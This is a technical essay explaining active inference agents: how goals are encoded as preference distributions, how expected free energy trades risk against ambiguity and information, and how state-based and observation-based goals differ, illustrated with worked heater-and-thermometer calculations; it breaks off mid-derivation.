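# Goals and model error in active inference agents: can their objectives be well defined and stable, and what do they do when their model is wrong?

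## What an active inference agent is

Active inference is a theory of how a living or artificial agent can perceive, learn and act using one probabilistic model of its surroundings. The agent uses the model to estimate the state of the world, predict what each course of action would lead to, and choose between those courses. Unlike most designs for artificial agents, active inference puts the goal in this same model, as a probability distribution over the states the agent should bring about or the sensor readings it should receive. The designer writes this distribution, and the agent looks for actions whose predicted results resemble it.

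The theory comes from neuroscience, mainly from the work of Karl Friston at University College London. *Five Fristonian Formulae* (Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues, 2025) describes how Friston's statistical methods for analysing brain scans led to the free energy principle. According to this principle, a system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were minimising free energy, a quantity that bounds how surprising its sensations are. It can do so by changing its beliefs to fit its sensations, or by acting to make its sensations fit its beliefs. *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior* (Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, 2024) traces the first idea to Hermann von Helmholtz, who in 1866 described perception as unconscious inference. It traces the second to cyberneticists such as Norbert Wiener, for whom goal-directed action meant setting a desired state, measuring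 the distance from it and acting to close the gap.

In an early demonstration, *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (2009), Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel simulated an agent that solved the mountain-car problem without any notion of reward. In this standard test, an underpowered car has to roll backwards before it can get up a hill. Friston and others later added explicit planning. They also hold that living things in general work this way, but an engineer can use the algorithm whether or not that is true.

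### A room and a model of the room

In this example, a room is either warm or cold, and an agent can switch on one of two heaters. The reliable heater always leaves the room warm, and the faulty heater leaves it cold one time in five. For simplicity, the room's earlier temperature does not affect either result. A thermometer shows "high" with probability 0.9 when the room is warm and 0.2 when it is cold; otherwise it shows "low".

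The real room, with its thermometer and heaters, is the generative process, which determines how states actually change and produce sensor readings. The agent never sees the temperature directly. It has the readings and a generative model, which is its own set of probabilities for how states change and produce readings. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) gives the process and the model the same mathematical form, a partially observable Markov decision process, in which a hidden state changes step by step under the agent's actions and each state produces an observation that may be noisy. The two are still separate objects. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) describes the model as a "more or less accurate" replica of the environment. The model may differ from the environment in ways that no setting of the model would correct,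 which is called misspecification.

The model has four main parts, each usually denoted by a letter. *Tutorial 1*, Heins's guide to the pymdp software package, builds a complete agent from them.

| Part | What it holds | In the room |
|---|---|---|
| A, the likelihood | The probability of each reading in each state | "High" with probability 0.9 if warm, 0.2 if cold |
| B, the transitions | The probability of each next state, given the present state and the action | Reliable heater: warm for certain. Faulty heater: warm 0.8, cold 0.2 |
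| C, the preferences | The preference distribution, which encodes the goal | Most of the probability on warm |
| D, the initial beliefs | The probability of each state at the start | Warm 0.5, cold 0.5 |

A "belief" here is a probability distribution over some variable, and the term does not imply conviction or conscious thought (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020, *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*).

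The agent repeatedly receives a reading, infers which state probably caused it, scores the available plans and takes an action. More slowly, it revises the probabilities in A and B based on what has happened.

### Perception

Suppose the agent starts with even beliefs and the thermometer shows "high". Bayes' rule gives the new belief that the room is warm:

P(warm | high) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

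With two states this is a one-line sum. The trouble lies in the denominator, which adds up the probability of the reading over everything that could have produced it. In a large model, with many states over many time steps, nobody can compute it. The agent instead keeps a simpler distribution, Q, and adjusts it until the variational free energy is as low as possible:

F = KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] − E[ln P(o | s)]

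Here s is the state, o is the reading, and E is an average over Q. The first term, the complexity, is a KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal. In this formula it measures how far the agent's new belief is from its previous one. The second term, the accuracy, measures how well the new belief accounts for the reading. Free energy is low when the new belief accounts for the reading well and stays close to the previous belief.

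The room example shows the trade-off between complexity and accuracy. If the agent ignores the reading and keeps its belief at 0.5, the complexity is zero but the accuracy is poor (−0.857), so F is 0.857. If it becomes certain that the room is warm, the accuracy improves to −0.105 but the complexity rises to 0.693, so F is about 0.80. At a belief of 0.82, the complexity is 0.219 and the accuracy is −0.379, so F is 0.598, the lowest value for any belief.

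That last figure equals −ln 0.55, the negative logarithm of the reading's probability under the model. This quantity is called the surprise. Free energy can never fall below the surprise, and it exceeds it by the KL divergence from Q to the correct Bayesian answer. In larger models, designers usually restrict Q, for instance by treating beliefs about different moments as independent, and some of that excess then remains however long the agent computes.

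### Planning and action

Variational free energy compares beliefs with a reading that the agent already has. A plan concerns readings that have not arrived yet, so planning needs a different score. For each policy π, meaning a sequence of actions under consideration, the agent computes an expected free energy. In the form that Da Costa and colleagues use, leaving learning aside for the moment, the score for one future time step is

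G(π) = KL[Q(s | π) ‖ C(s)] + E[H[P(o | s)]]

and the agent adds the scores up over the steps of the plan. The first term, the risk, is the distance between the states that the agent predicts under the policy and the states that the preference distribution favours. The second, the ambiguity, is the average entropy H of the readings, or how noisy the agent expects its sensors to be in the states it will reach. Da Costa and colleagues give the example of switching on a light in the dark: the action makes later observations more informative, so it lowers ambiguity.

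Suppose the designer sets C to 0.99 for warm and 0.01 for cold. With the reliable heater, the agent predicts a warm room with certainty, so the risk is 0.010. With the faulty heater, it predicts a warm room with probability 0.8, so the risk is 0.429. The faulty heater's ambiguity is also slightly higher, 0.360 compared with 0.325, because the thermometer is a little noisier in a cold room. Adding risk and ambiguity gives 0.335 for the reliable heater and 0.789 for the faulty one, and a lower total is better.

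When the preferences concern readings, expected free energy can be rewritten as the negative of the sum of two values. Pragmatic value is how well the policy is expected to meet the preferences, and epistemic value is how much the agent is expected to learn about the state from the readings. The literature describes such agents as curious because a policy can score well for the information it is expected to yield. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) compares four rival definitions of expected free energy, and it matters a good deal whether the preferences concern states or readings.

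To get from scores to a choice, the agent applies a softmax, which converts any list of numbers into probabilities:

Q(π) = exp(−γ G(π)) / (the sum of the same expression over all policies)

The number γ is the precision of the choice. When γ is 1, the reliable heater has a probability of about 0.61 and the faulty one 0.39. When γ is 10, the reliable heater has a probability of 0.99. Fuller versions also weigh each policy by how well it explains the readings so far, and may add a term for habit.

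The designer must also decide how the agent uses the probabilities of its policies to choose an action. Torresan and colleagues let their agents add up the probability of all policies that recommend a given next action, and take the action with the highest total. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) note in *Active inference* that many implementations instead draw an action at random according to those probabilities. With the same model and goal, at γ = 1, an agent using the first rule picks the reliable heater every time, while one using the second picks the faulty heater about four times in ten.

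After the agent acts, its prediction becomes the starting point for the next round of perception. If it has switched on the faulty heater, it starts by assigning a probability of 0.8 to warm. If the thermometer then shows "low", that probability falls to one third.

This kind of planning has two recurring limits. The first is the amount of computation it needs, because the number of policies grows quickly with the horizon. In the three-by-three grid where Torresan and colleagues tested their agents, four possible moves and a horizon of four steps already make 256 policies, of which six reach the goal. Ten steps would make more than a million. Da Costa and colleagues describe how to reduce the computation by dropping any policy whose score has fallen far behind the best, but they concede that this is not enough for long horizons. The second limit is that a policy in the standard form is a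 fixed list of actions. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, a 2026 paper, stresses that the score leaves out how later actions would depend on what the agent observes in the meantime. The room agent can evaluate "faulty heater, then reliable heater", but without an extension of the method it cannot evaluate "faulty heater, then the reliable one if the thermometer still shows low".

A reinforcement learning agent learns whatever behaviour maximises a numerical reward, and tries to spend all its time in the most rewarding state. An active inference agent instead, as Sajid and colleagues put it, tries to spend time in states in proportion to the probability that its preferences give to their outcomes. It also has a reason to seek information even when it prefers no outcome over another.

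### Learning

So far the agent has known A and B. If it has to learn them, it holds beliefs about those probabilities too, and the expected free energy gains two terms, which Torresan and colleagues write as

G = risk + ambiguity − novelty(A) − novelty(B)

Each novelty term is the information that the agent expects to gain about one part of its model. Because the terms have a minus sign, the agent rates a policy higher the more it expects to learn from it. An agent that did not know how often the faulty heater fails would have a reason to try it, even if a reliable heater were available. That reason would weaken as the agent learned the failure rate.

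*Learning action-oriented models through active inference* (Tschantz, Seth and Buckley, 2020) describes a simulated bacterium that has to find its way to food. Agents that only pursued this goal while learning could fall into what the paper calls a "bad bootstrap", in which a poor early model led to poor actions, and those actions produced data that left the model uncorrected. Agents that also valued information avoided this problem.

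The agent learns by counting. Suppose the room agent's knowledge of the thermometer consists of ten remembered cases in a warm room, nine "high" and one "low", and ten in a cold room, two "high" and eight "low". It then receives the "high" reading from before. The agent does not know which state produced the reading, so it splits the new case according to its belief, using the rule that Da Costa and colleagues derive. It adds 0.82 to the count for "high when warm" and 0.18 to the count for "high when cold". Its estimate of the probability of a "high" reading rises from 0.900 to 0.908 for a warm room and from 0.200 to 0.214 for a cold room.

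Under this rule, the agent learns from what it believes happened, so errors in perception carry over into the model. The counts only grow, so the agent becomes steadily more confident and each new case changes its beliefs less. Da Costa and colleagues consider this acceptable as long as the environment stays roughly constant. Structure learning, in which the agent revises which states and causal links the model contains, is slower still, and they say it lacks a complete set of mechanisms.

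### Where people use it

Active inference is still used mainly in neuroscience. Researchers build a simulated agent, give it a laboratory task and compare its internal quantities with brain recordings. Recent examples include *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* and *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (2026), which both concern the frontal cortex's role in planning and abstraction.

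In robotics, *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks* (Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) reports that its agent outperformed the best existing methods on three household tasks in Habitat, a benchmark that simulates a mobile robot with an arm. Experiments on physical robots are more modest. In *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference* (2025), a robot with six degrees of freedom, including its gripper, learned from human demonstrations to handle balls, a pot lid and a few dishes in front of a single camera.

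Work on artificial agents more generally is still small in scale. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, observe that earlier planners based on expected free energy had explored only in models whose structure the designer supplied. Their agent learns its model from scratch with neural networks, and they tested it on four simulated control problems. By its tenth episode, it kept a pendulum upright in 75% of the steps and a pole on a cart upright in 89%, more than any of the reinforcement learning methods they compared it with. Without the terms for information, it failed to reach the goal in that episode on three of the four problems. This is good evidence that the full score can guide learning, but the problems are far simpler than those that the best AI systems of 2026 handle. Developers train those systems mainly by having large neural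 networks predict text and then refining them with reinforcement learning, so findings about active inference agents may not apply to them.

The room agent behaves sensibly because its goal is simple and doesn't change, and its model is correct. Each of these conditions can fail. The goal may not be well defined, because "keep the room warm" has to be turned into a particular set of probabilities, which may refer either to the room or to the thermometer. The goal may not last once the agent starts to revise the model that contains it. The model may also be wrong, for example because the thermometer sticks or the reliable heater breaks, and we then need to ask what the agent does.

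## How a goal is written as a probability distribution

Before the room agent can use the goal "keep the room warm", the designer has to assign a probability to each state. Assigning 0.8 to warm leads to different behaviour from assigning 0.99. To explain why, we start with reward, the more familiar way to give an artificial agent a goal.

### From reward to preference

A reward function gives each state s a number R(s), which is higher for better states. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, turn such a function into a preference distribution with the formula

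C(s) = exp(β R(s)) / (the sum of exp(β R) over all states)

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

ln C(s) = β R(s) + a constant

The log-probability of a state equals its reward times β, plus a constant that is the same for every state. β sets how strongly the agent favours the better states. If warm has a reward of 1 and cold a reward of 0, then β = 1.39 gives warm a probability of 0.8, and β = 4.60 gives it 0.99. At β = 0 both states get 0.5, so the agent has no goal.

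Up to this point, reward and preference are two ways of writing the same thing. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, show that if the total reward of a course of events is rewritten as a log-probability, maximising its expected value is the same as minimising a cross-entropy. The cross-entropy is the average of −ln C over the outcomes that the agent predicts, or how surprising those outcomes would be if the preferences were a forecast. An active inference agent, however, minimises risk, and risk has a second term:

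risk = E[−ln C(s)] − H[Q(s | π)]

The first term is the cross-entropy, which a reward maximiser would also minimise. The second is the entropy of the predicted states, which measures how spread out they are. It is subtracted, so uncertainty about a plan's results counts in the plan's favour. The agent therefore aims to match the spread of C, whereas a reward maximiser would aim only for the best state.

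### Two heaters and two preferences

The table gives the scores of the two heaters under both preferences, in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. The agent picks the heater with the lower total.

| Preference for warm | Heater | Cross-entropy | Entropy | Risk | Ambiguity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Reliable | 0.223 | 0 | 0.223 | 0.325 | 0.548 |
| 0.8 | Faulty | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.360 | 0.360 |
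| 0.99 | Reliable | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.325 | 0.335 |
| 0.99 | Faulty | 0.929 | 0.500 | 0.429 | 0.360 | 0.789 |

With a preference of 0.8 for a warm room, the agent picks the faulty heater. That heater leaves the room warm eight times in ten, which matches C exactly, so its risk is zero. With a preference of 0.99, the agent picks the reliable heater. The switch happens at about 0.91, so a preference of 0.9 may sound strong but still leads the agent to choose the faulty heater. A reward maximiser would choose the reliable heater at any positive β.

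The conflict arises only if some plan has an uncertain result. If every plan led to one state for certain, the entropy would always be zero and risk would rank the plans just as reward does. Even then, an agent can still match its preferences if it chooses its actions at random from a softmax. For example, one switch might always warm the room and another always leave it cold. If the preference for warm is 0.8 and we ignore ambiguity, a softmax with γ = 1 gives the two switches probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so an agent that samples its action from these probabilities leaves the room cold one time in five.

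If the designer assigns probability 1 to warm and 0 to cold, the surprise of a cold room is infinite. When every available plan carries some chance of a cold room, every plan then has infinite risk and the agent cannot rank them. The designer therefore has to give the outcomes to be avoided some small probability above 0, and the value chosen affects what the agent does.

### Whether matching is a flaw

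Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, count matching as an advantage. They argue that minimising risk makes an agent avoid outcomes that its preferences disfavour, which would suit applications such as robot-assisted surgery. They add that users can state the agent's goals explicitly in its model. The arithmetic supports the first claim only in part. Risk rises steeply when a plan gives real probability to an outcome that C makes very rare, which is why the faulty heater scores so badly at 0.99. At 0.8, though, the agent accepts the same one-in-five chance of a cold room even though it could have avoided it.

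Matching also limits how far an agent will pursue its goal. Suppose C is 0.99 for warm, and the agent can choose between a heating system that works 99% of the time and a more elaborate one that works 99.99% of the time. If both cost nothing, a reward maximiser chooses the elaborate one. For the matching agent, the simpler system has a risk of zero and the elaborate one a risk of 0.009, so the agent chooses the simpler one (the difference in ambiguity, about 0.002, is too small to change this). Such an agent has no reason to keep gathering resources to rule out the last small chance of failure, which people worried about machines that pursue one quantity to extremes might welcome. But the designer gets this limit by making a 1% failure rate part of the goal, so the agent rejects a free improvement in reliability, which may be acceptable for heating a room but not for operating on a patient.

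Some of the restraint that people hope for doesn't depend on matching a distribution. An agent has no reason to heat a room to 40 degrees if its preference distribution over temperatures peaks at 21, and the same is true of an agent whose reward function peaks at 21.

I think matching is useful when the designer means C as a target frequency, but a flaw when the designer means it as a strength of desire. Most people who wrote 0.8 for warm would mean that they much prefer a warm room, and would not expect the agent to aim for a cold room one day in five. The formula doesn't distinguish the two meanings. The usual remedy is to raise β, which removes the flaw but also the limit, because the agent then behaves more like a reward maximiser.

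### Hard goals, soft goals and intermediate goals

Torresan and colleagues point out that researchers had hardly studied how designers should choose C. They compared four ways of choosing it in the three-by-three grid mentioned earlier. Agents started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right corner, with no obstacles in the way. A hard goal put nearly all the probability on one square, while a soft goal spread it over the squares according to their distance from the target. Half of the agents also had intermediate goals, given as a different preference distribution for each time step, which together traced a path to the corner. The others had the same distribution, centred on the corner, at every step.

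The agents could see which square they were on, and every move worked as intended. But they had to learn where each move led, and they kept no record of their past actions. Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents of each type for 200 episodes. Each episode lasted five steps including the start, long enough only for the six shortest paths.

| | Hard goal | Soft goal |
|---|---|---|
| With intermediate goals | All ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards | Slower to learn, and success fell below 100% in several episodes even after the seventeenth |
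| Without intermediate goals | A sharp drop around episode 50, then at least 60% success in most episodes; on the goal square 14.2% of the time | The same pattern with a deeper drop; on the goal square 15% of the time |

An agent could be on the goal square in at most one step out of five, so the last two percentages can be at most 20%. They correspond to success in roughly 71% and 75% of episodes. With ten agents of each type, that difference is too small to show that soft goals are better.

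Soft goals with intermediate steps gave a weaker result because a well-trained agent's predictions cannot match them. Every move works, so the agent predicts exactly one square for each step of a plan, but the preference is spread over several squares. The risk of all the policies ended up between 2 and 4, with no clear gap between those that reached the goal and those that did not.

The drop around episode 50 occurred because agents without intermediate goals came to rate some failing policies, which they had seldom tried, above successful ones. Suppose the preference is 0.99 for the goal square and 0.00125 for each of the other eight. If a familiar policy is certain to put the agent on a wrong square, the risk at that step is 6.68. If the agent instead gives all nine squares equal probability because it doesn't know where a policy leads, the risk is only 3.75, since a flat distribution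 is closer to the preference than a sharp peak on the wrong square is. A successful policy that reaches the goal on the fourth step has a total risk of about 20.1. A policy with unknown results at all four steps has a total of about 15.0, so the agent rates it higher. Intermediate goals remove the problem because the successful policy then matches its target at every step, which lowers its total risk to about 0.04.

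Two things kept these agents from failing altogether. The unfamiliar policies fitted the agents' past observations badly, which lowered their probability somewhat. The agents also chose each action by adding up the probabilities of the policies that prescribed it next, and the six successful policies, which consist only of moves right and down, usually determined the choice. When an agent tried an unfamiliar policy, it learned where the policy led. Torresan and colleagues describe this as an extra drive to explore that comes from the risk term, on top of the novelty terms that designers include for that purpose.

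The most successful agents, those with hard and intermediate goals, learned the least about the grid because they settled on one path. The agents without intermediate goals made more mistakes but eventually discovered all six paths. Torresan and colleagues suggest that this might make them more robust if a path became blocked, but they never blocked one to test this. Designers who already knew a solution chose the intermediate goals, and in a larger problem designers often won't know one. Torresan and colleagues compare choosing C to designing a reward function, and intermediate goals to the hints that engineers add to rewards to speed up learning.

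### Planning further ahead

Raising β makes an active inference agent more like a reward maximiser, though not always a good one. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues prove that, as β grows without limit, the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. If several sequences tie for the highest expected reward and the agent can observe the state directly, it picks the one that leaves its future states most varied, which they describe as keeping options open. The proof assumes that the agent knows the true transition probabilities and that its estimates of the present state are exact.

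Even then, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues show that the standard method is guaranteed to choose the best action only when planning one step ahead. When planning further ahead, it compares fixed sequences of actions, and it gives weight to later actions that the agent would never choose after seeing how the earlier ones turned out.

For example, a house has a stove that warms the room seven times in ten and a control panel that starts at random in one of two modes, which the agent can see. The left button warms the room in one mode and the right button does in the other, so the plans "panel, then left" and "panel, then right" each work half the time. With a preference of 0.99 for a warm room at the end, each of these plans has a risk of 1.61, compared with 0.78 for the stove. The agent therefore lights the stove, although turning on the panel and then pressing the correct button for the mode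 it sees would work every time.

*Sophisticated Inference* (2020) introduced a recursive score that fixes this. Where the agent can observe the state directly, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues write it as

G(a now | s now) = KL[Q(s next) ‖ C] + E[G(best next action | s next)]

The agent works out the best response to each state it might reach and averages the scores of those responses. The panel then has a risk of 0.010, and the agent chooses it. When states are hidden, the agent does the same with its future beliefs, by working out what it would believe after each possible reading and what it would then do. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large β, this method chooses the reward-maximising action over any finite horizon. In that limit it coincides with backward induction, an older method that decides the last action first and works back to the present.

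Planning this way takes a lot of computation. With four actions and two possible readings, each further step multiplies the branches of the search by eight, so four steps make 4,096. An agent can cut off branches that begin with an improbable action, but *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) warns that it may then miss preferred outcomes deeper in the tree. The paper proposes avoiding the tree by computing scores backwards from the final step. In practice, sophisticated agents also use approximate beliefs, so they only approximate the ideal that the proof describes.

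### Goals as end states

In *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023), the designer specifies the goal as an intended end state, separately from C, and the agent reasons backwards from it. The agent lists every state that could lead to the end state in one move, then every state that could lead to those in one move, and so on until the list includes its current state. It uses this to work out which states to avoid at the next step, and adds a large penalty to plans that are likely to enter them. It still chooses between the remaining plans by their ordinary score.

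In the room example, adding an end state overrides the matching. Suppose the room is cold, the preference for warm is 0.8, and the designer adds "warm" as an end state, with a penalty of 6.9 nats for being anywhere else. The faulty heater's one-in-five chance of a cold room then adds 1.38 to its score, raising it to 1.74. The reliable heater's score stays at 0.548, which is now the lower of the two, so the agent chooses it.

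Friston and colleagues tried the method on three problems. The first was a small version of Pong in which the agent received random input whenever it missed the ball. Without an end state, the agent had no preference for hitting the ball. It learned that misses led to unpredictable readings, and the ambiguity term made it avoid them. This was enough for rallies of up to seven hits, but on a wider and shallower court its rallies did not exceed four. An agent with hitting the ball as its end state managed rallies of four to six hits after about a minute of simulated time and played fluently after three minutes. The run without an end state lasted only about two minutes, so some of the later fluency may have come from longer practice.

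The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about rearranging balls on three pegs, gives a cleaner comparison. Two agents that looked only one step ahead tried the same 100 problems. The agent with ordinary preferences failed on every problem that needed five or more moves, while the agent with an end state solved them all, including some that needed eight or more.

In the third problem, a maze, the agent had both an end state and a preference for permitted squares over forbidden ones. When the preference for permitted squares was about 0.73, the agent took a short cut across a forbidden square, but when it was about 0.98, the agent found a route of about 20 steps that avoided them all. The stronger preference made the program exclude forbidden squares from its backward search, so increasing the preference in C turned it into a strict rule.

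Friston and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits only agents with precisely stated goals and precise knowledge of what each action does. The backward search also treats a move as possible if its probability exceeds a small threshold, so an agent may choose a short route that rarely works over a longer, reliable one.

### What the search for information does to a goal

So far the goal has competed with the entropy term inside risk. An agent that also values information has another reason to depart from a specified reward. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, measures this departure by comparing three planners. An ideal planner takes into account that later readings will improve its later choices. A naive planner acts as if no more readings will come. The standard active inference planner makes the same forecasts as the naive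 one but adds a bonus for expected information, and Wei's main result is that this bonus makes up for part of what the forecasts leave out. (Wei puts preferences on sensor readings, but the argument carries over to rewards for states.)

Wei's result sets an upper limit on how much reward each planner loses compared with the ideal. The naive planner's limit includes a term that grows with the square of the planning horizon. For the active inference planner, Wei subtracts from it a term proportional to the horizon. This is weaker support than it sounds, because a smaller upper limit does not prove that the losses are smaller. Wei also has to assume that the reward is large enough to outweigh the information, and that each step yields at least 2 nats of information. The room cannot meet the second condition, because a question with two possible answers can yield at most 0.69 nats. Even the nine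 squares of Torresan's grid could yield at most 2.2 nats.

Wei warns that information may "distract" the agent from its task when the reward is not large enough. In the room example, an agent that uses the reliable heater already knows that the room will be warm, so the thermometer reading gives it no information. If it uses the faulty heater, it is unsure of the temperature, and the reading gives it 0.19 nats of information on average. That information is useless, because the earlier temperature has no effect on either heater. Yet if the agent values a warm room over a cold one by less than about 0.95 nats, it picks the faulty heater, because it is rewarded for resolving the uncertainty that this choice creates.

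Sophisticated planning does not cure this. It already counts the practical benefit of information, because it works out how later readings would change later actions. The bonus then comes on top, and the agent may gather more information than its task requires. Wei shows that the agent in effect maximises

R + (1/β) × expected information gain

so the designer controls the distraction with the same β that controls matching. The proofs of Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues fit this picture, since they hold in the limit where β is so large that information counts only as a tie-breaker.

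Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, defend the bonus. They argue that designers of other agents that value information have to tune the weight on information for each task, whereas expected free energy fixes it at 1 because reward and information are both in nats. But the designer still chooses how many nats a reward is worth. Doubling every reward would not change how a reward maximiser behaves, but it would halve the relative weight that an active inference agent gives to information.

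Their experiments used tasks in which an agent loses some reward for each observation it makes before committing to an answer. In Tileworld, on an eight-by-eight grid, an agent with the fixed weight succeeded in 66.5% of runs, compared with 2.5% for a rival planner. When they varied the weight in five tasks, a weight of 1 earned the most reward in two and a weight of 0.5 in the other three. The fixed weight did well where the penalty for a wrong answer was much larger than the reward for a right one, because observing first is worthwhile there anyway. Where the penalty and reward were equal, the agent kept observing longer than the reward justified.

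## Goals about sensor readings and goals about the world

A designer who wants a warm room can define the preference distribution over the room's temperature or over the thermometer's readings. The literature contains both kinds of goal, each with a different expected free energy. The choice can change what the agent does, and it matters most when the agent can change the reading without changing the room's temperature.

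### Two versions of the score

When the preferences concern readings, the risk compares predicted readings with preferred ones, and the ambiguity stays as it was:

G(π) = KL[Q(o | π) ‖ C(o)] + E[H[P(o | s)]]

*A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) defines expected free energy this way. *Active Inference for Self-Organizing Multi-LLM Systems* (2024) uses an equivalent form in experiments with a system of several language models.

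To compare the two versions in the room, we first have to translate a preference about the temperature into one about the thermometer. If c is the preference for warm, the thermometer's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give the corresponding preference for "high":

C(high) = 0.9c + 0.2(1 − c)

A preference of 0.8 for warm becomes 0.76 for "high", and a preference of 0.99 becomes 0.893. The table gives the total score of each heater under both versions.

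| Preference for warm | Preferences over states: reliable | Preferences over states: faulty | Preferences over readings: reliable | Preferences over readings: faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.548 | 0.360 | 0.390 | 0.360 |
| 0.88 | 0.453 | 0.386 | 0.352 | 0.370 |
| 0.99 | 0.335 | 0.789 | 0.325 | 0.431 |

The margins shrink when the goal is about the readings instead of the room. At a preference of 0.8, the faulty heater's lead falls from 0.188 to 0.030, and at 0.99 the reliable heater's lead falls from 0.454 to 0.106. The thermometer is sometimes wrong, so the plans differ less in the readings they produce than in how likely they are to warm the room. A room that is certainly warm gives "high" 90% of the time, and one with an 80% chance of being warm still gives it 76% of the time. Even at the stronger preference, an agent that samples its actions with γ = 1 would choose the reliable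 heater with a probability of 0.53 instead of 0.61.

At 0.88, the agent with preferences over states picks the faulty heater, while the agent with the corresponding preferences over readings picks the reliable one.

### Four formulations

*Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, by Champion, Bowman and colleagues, sorts the definitions in the literature into four formulations. Below are the four, with their scores for the two heaters when the preference for warm is 0.8.

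| Formulation | What the agent adds up | Reliable | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk over states plus ambiguity | Distance of predicted states from preferred states, plus noise in the readings | 0.548 | 0.360 |
| Expected energy minus entropy | Surprise of the predicted states and readings under the preferences, minus the spread of the predicted states | 0.548 | 0.360 |
| Risk over observations plus ambiguity | Distance of predicted readings from preferred readings, plus noise in the readings | 0.390 | 0.360 |
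| Information gain and pragmatic value | Surprise of the predicted readings under the preferences, minus the information they are expected to give about the state | 0.390 | 0.360 |

The first two are always equal, and so are the last two. Champion and colleagues show that the first pair never scores lower than the second if the preferences assume the same relation between states and readings as the agent's model does. The gap is the average KL divergence between the agent's beliefs about the room after a reading and the beliefs that the preference distribution implies after the same reading. With the reliable heater, the agent remains certain that the room is warm even after a "low" reading, but the preference distribution then gives warm a probability of only one third. Over both readings, the divergence averages 0.158. With the faulty heater, the predictions match the preferences exactly,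 so there is no gap.

Neither pair is a fully satisfactory definition. A 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston justifies the state version by deriving it from the assumption that the agent's states will follow its preference distribution at some future time. But the other pair cannot be derived from the state version. They are only lower bounds on it, and a plan that minimises a lower bound may not minimise the score itself. Someone who starts from risk over observations can connect all four formulations, but Champion and colleagues know of no rigorous derivation of that starting point, which rests on its intuitive appeal.

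They add that minimising the upper bound will also minimise the score it bounds. The room is a counterexample, because at a preference of 0.88 the faulty heater has the lowest upper bound (0.386) but the reliable heater has the lowest score (0.352). The paper also leaves open whether the two definitions can lead to different behaviour, and the room shows that they can.

Other researchers disagree about how much the two versions differ. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, call them mathematically equivalent, while de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, treat them as distinct cost functions. The heaters' scores support treating them as distinct. But the versions coincide when the state can be inferred from each reading without error. Friston and colleagues, in *The free energy principle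 made simpler but not too simple* (2022), arrive at that case from physics by considering systems with almost no random fluctuations. Ambiguity is close to zero in such systems, so the result has little bearing on agents with noisy sensors.

### Readings that no room would produce

As the preference for a warm room rises from 0 to 1, the corresponding preference for "high" rises only from 0.2 to 0.9. If a designer sets the preference for "high" to 0.99, no preference about the room matches it, because solving the equation gives warm a probability of 1.13 and cold a probability of −0.13. Champion and colleagues call the assumption behind this equation the likelihood constraint. In their example, a sensor is right 60% of the time in each of two states. If the designer prefers one reading with a probability of 0.8, the implied "probabilities" of the states are 2 and −1.

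The agent can still plan with such a preference. When its preference for "high" is 0.99, the reliable heater scores 0.470 and the faulty one 0.922, so the agent sensibly chooses the reliable one. Champion and colleagues accept that working agents can use either kind of preference. Problems arise when a designer combines both kinds in one agent, or assumes that a goal about readings must stand for some goal about the world.

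An incompatible preference also keeps the agent from fully reaching its target. Even in a room that is certainly warm, the thermometer shows "high" only 90% of the time, so the agent can reduce the risk below 0.144 only by changing the thermometer.

### Whether the goal belongs in the model

Researchers usually describe the goal as part of the agent's generative model. According to Rosas and colleagues, the agent treats courses of events with a high return as more probable in advance. Champion and colleagues object that the model already contains a probability for each reading, which is how likely the agent thinks that reading is. If the agent thinks the room is equally likely to be warm or not, it expects "high" with probability 0.55. If its preference for a warm room is 0.99, its preference for "high" is 0.893. The expectation and the preference serve different purposes, but some earlier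 papers treated them as the same, and one compared the agent to a "crooked scientist" who designs experiments to confirm what he already believes. Champion and colleagues therefore use one distribution to forecast what will happen and another as a target for what should happen.

They also prove that careless mixing has a cost. Suppose that the target and the model agree on how likely each reading is in each state, and also on what each reading implies about the state. By Bayes' rule,

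P(o | s) P(s) / P(o) = P(o | s) C(s) / C(o)

The first factor cancels on both sides, so P(s) is proportional to C(s). Since both are probability distributions, they must be equal. An agent with a preference of 0.99 for a warm room would then have to start out 99% sure that the room is warm, so it would have little reason to heat the room. Champion and colleagues find this problem only in older presentations of the theory.

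Millidge and colleagues had already favoured giving an agent two models, an accurate one and a copy biased towards the agent's goals. They point out that an agent with only the biased model would struggle to make accurate predictions.

### Where the reward for information comes from

The usual argument for expected free energy says that an organism must minimise free energy, so it must expect to choose plans that will minimise its free energy in the future. Millidge and colleagues checked whether expected free energy is in fact that future quantity. They took the variational free energy used in perception, applied it to a future moment and averaged over the readings that the agent predicts. They call the result the free energy of the future:

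Free energy of the future = E[ln Q(s | o) − ln C(o, s)]

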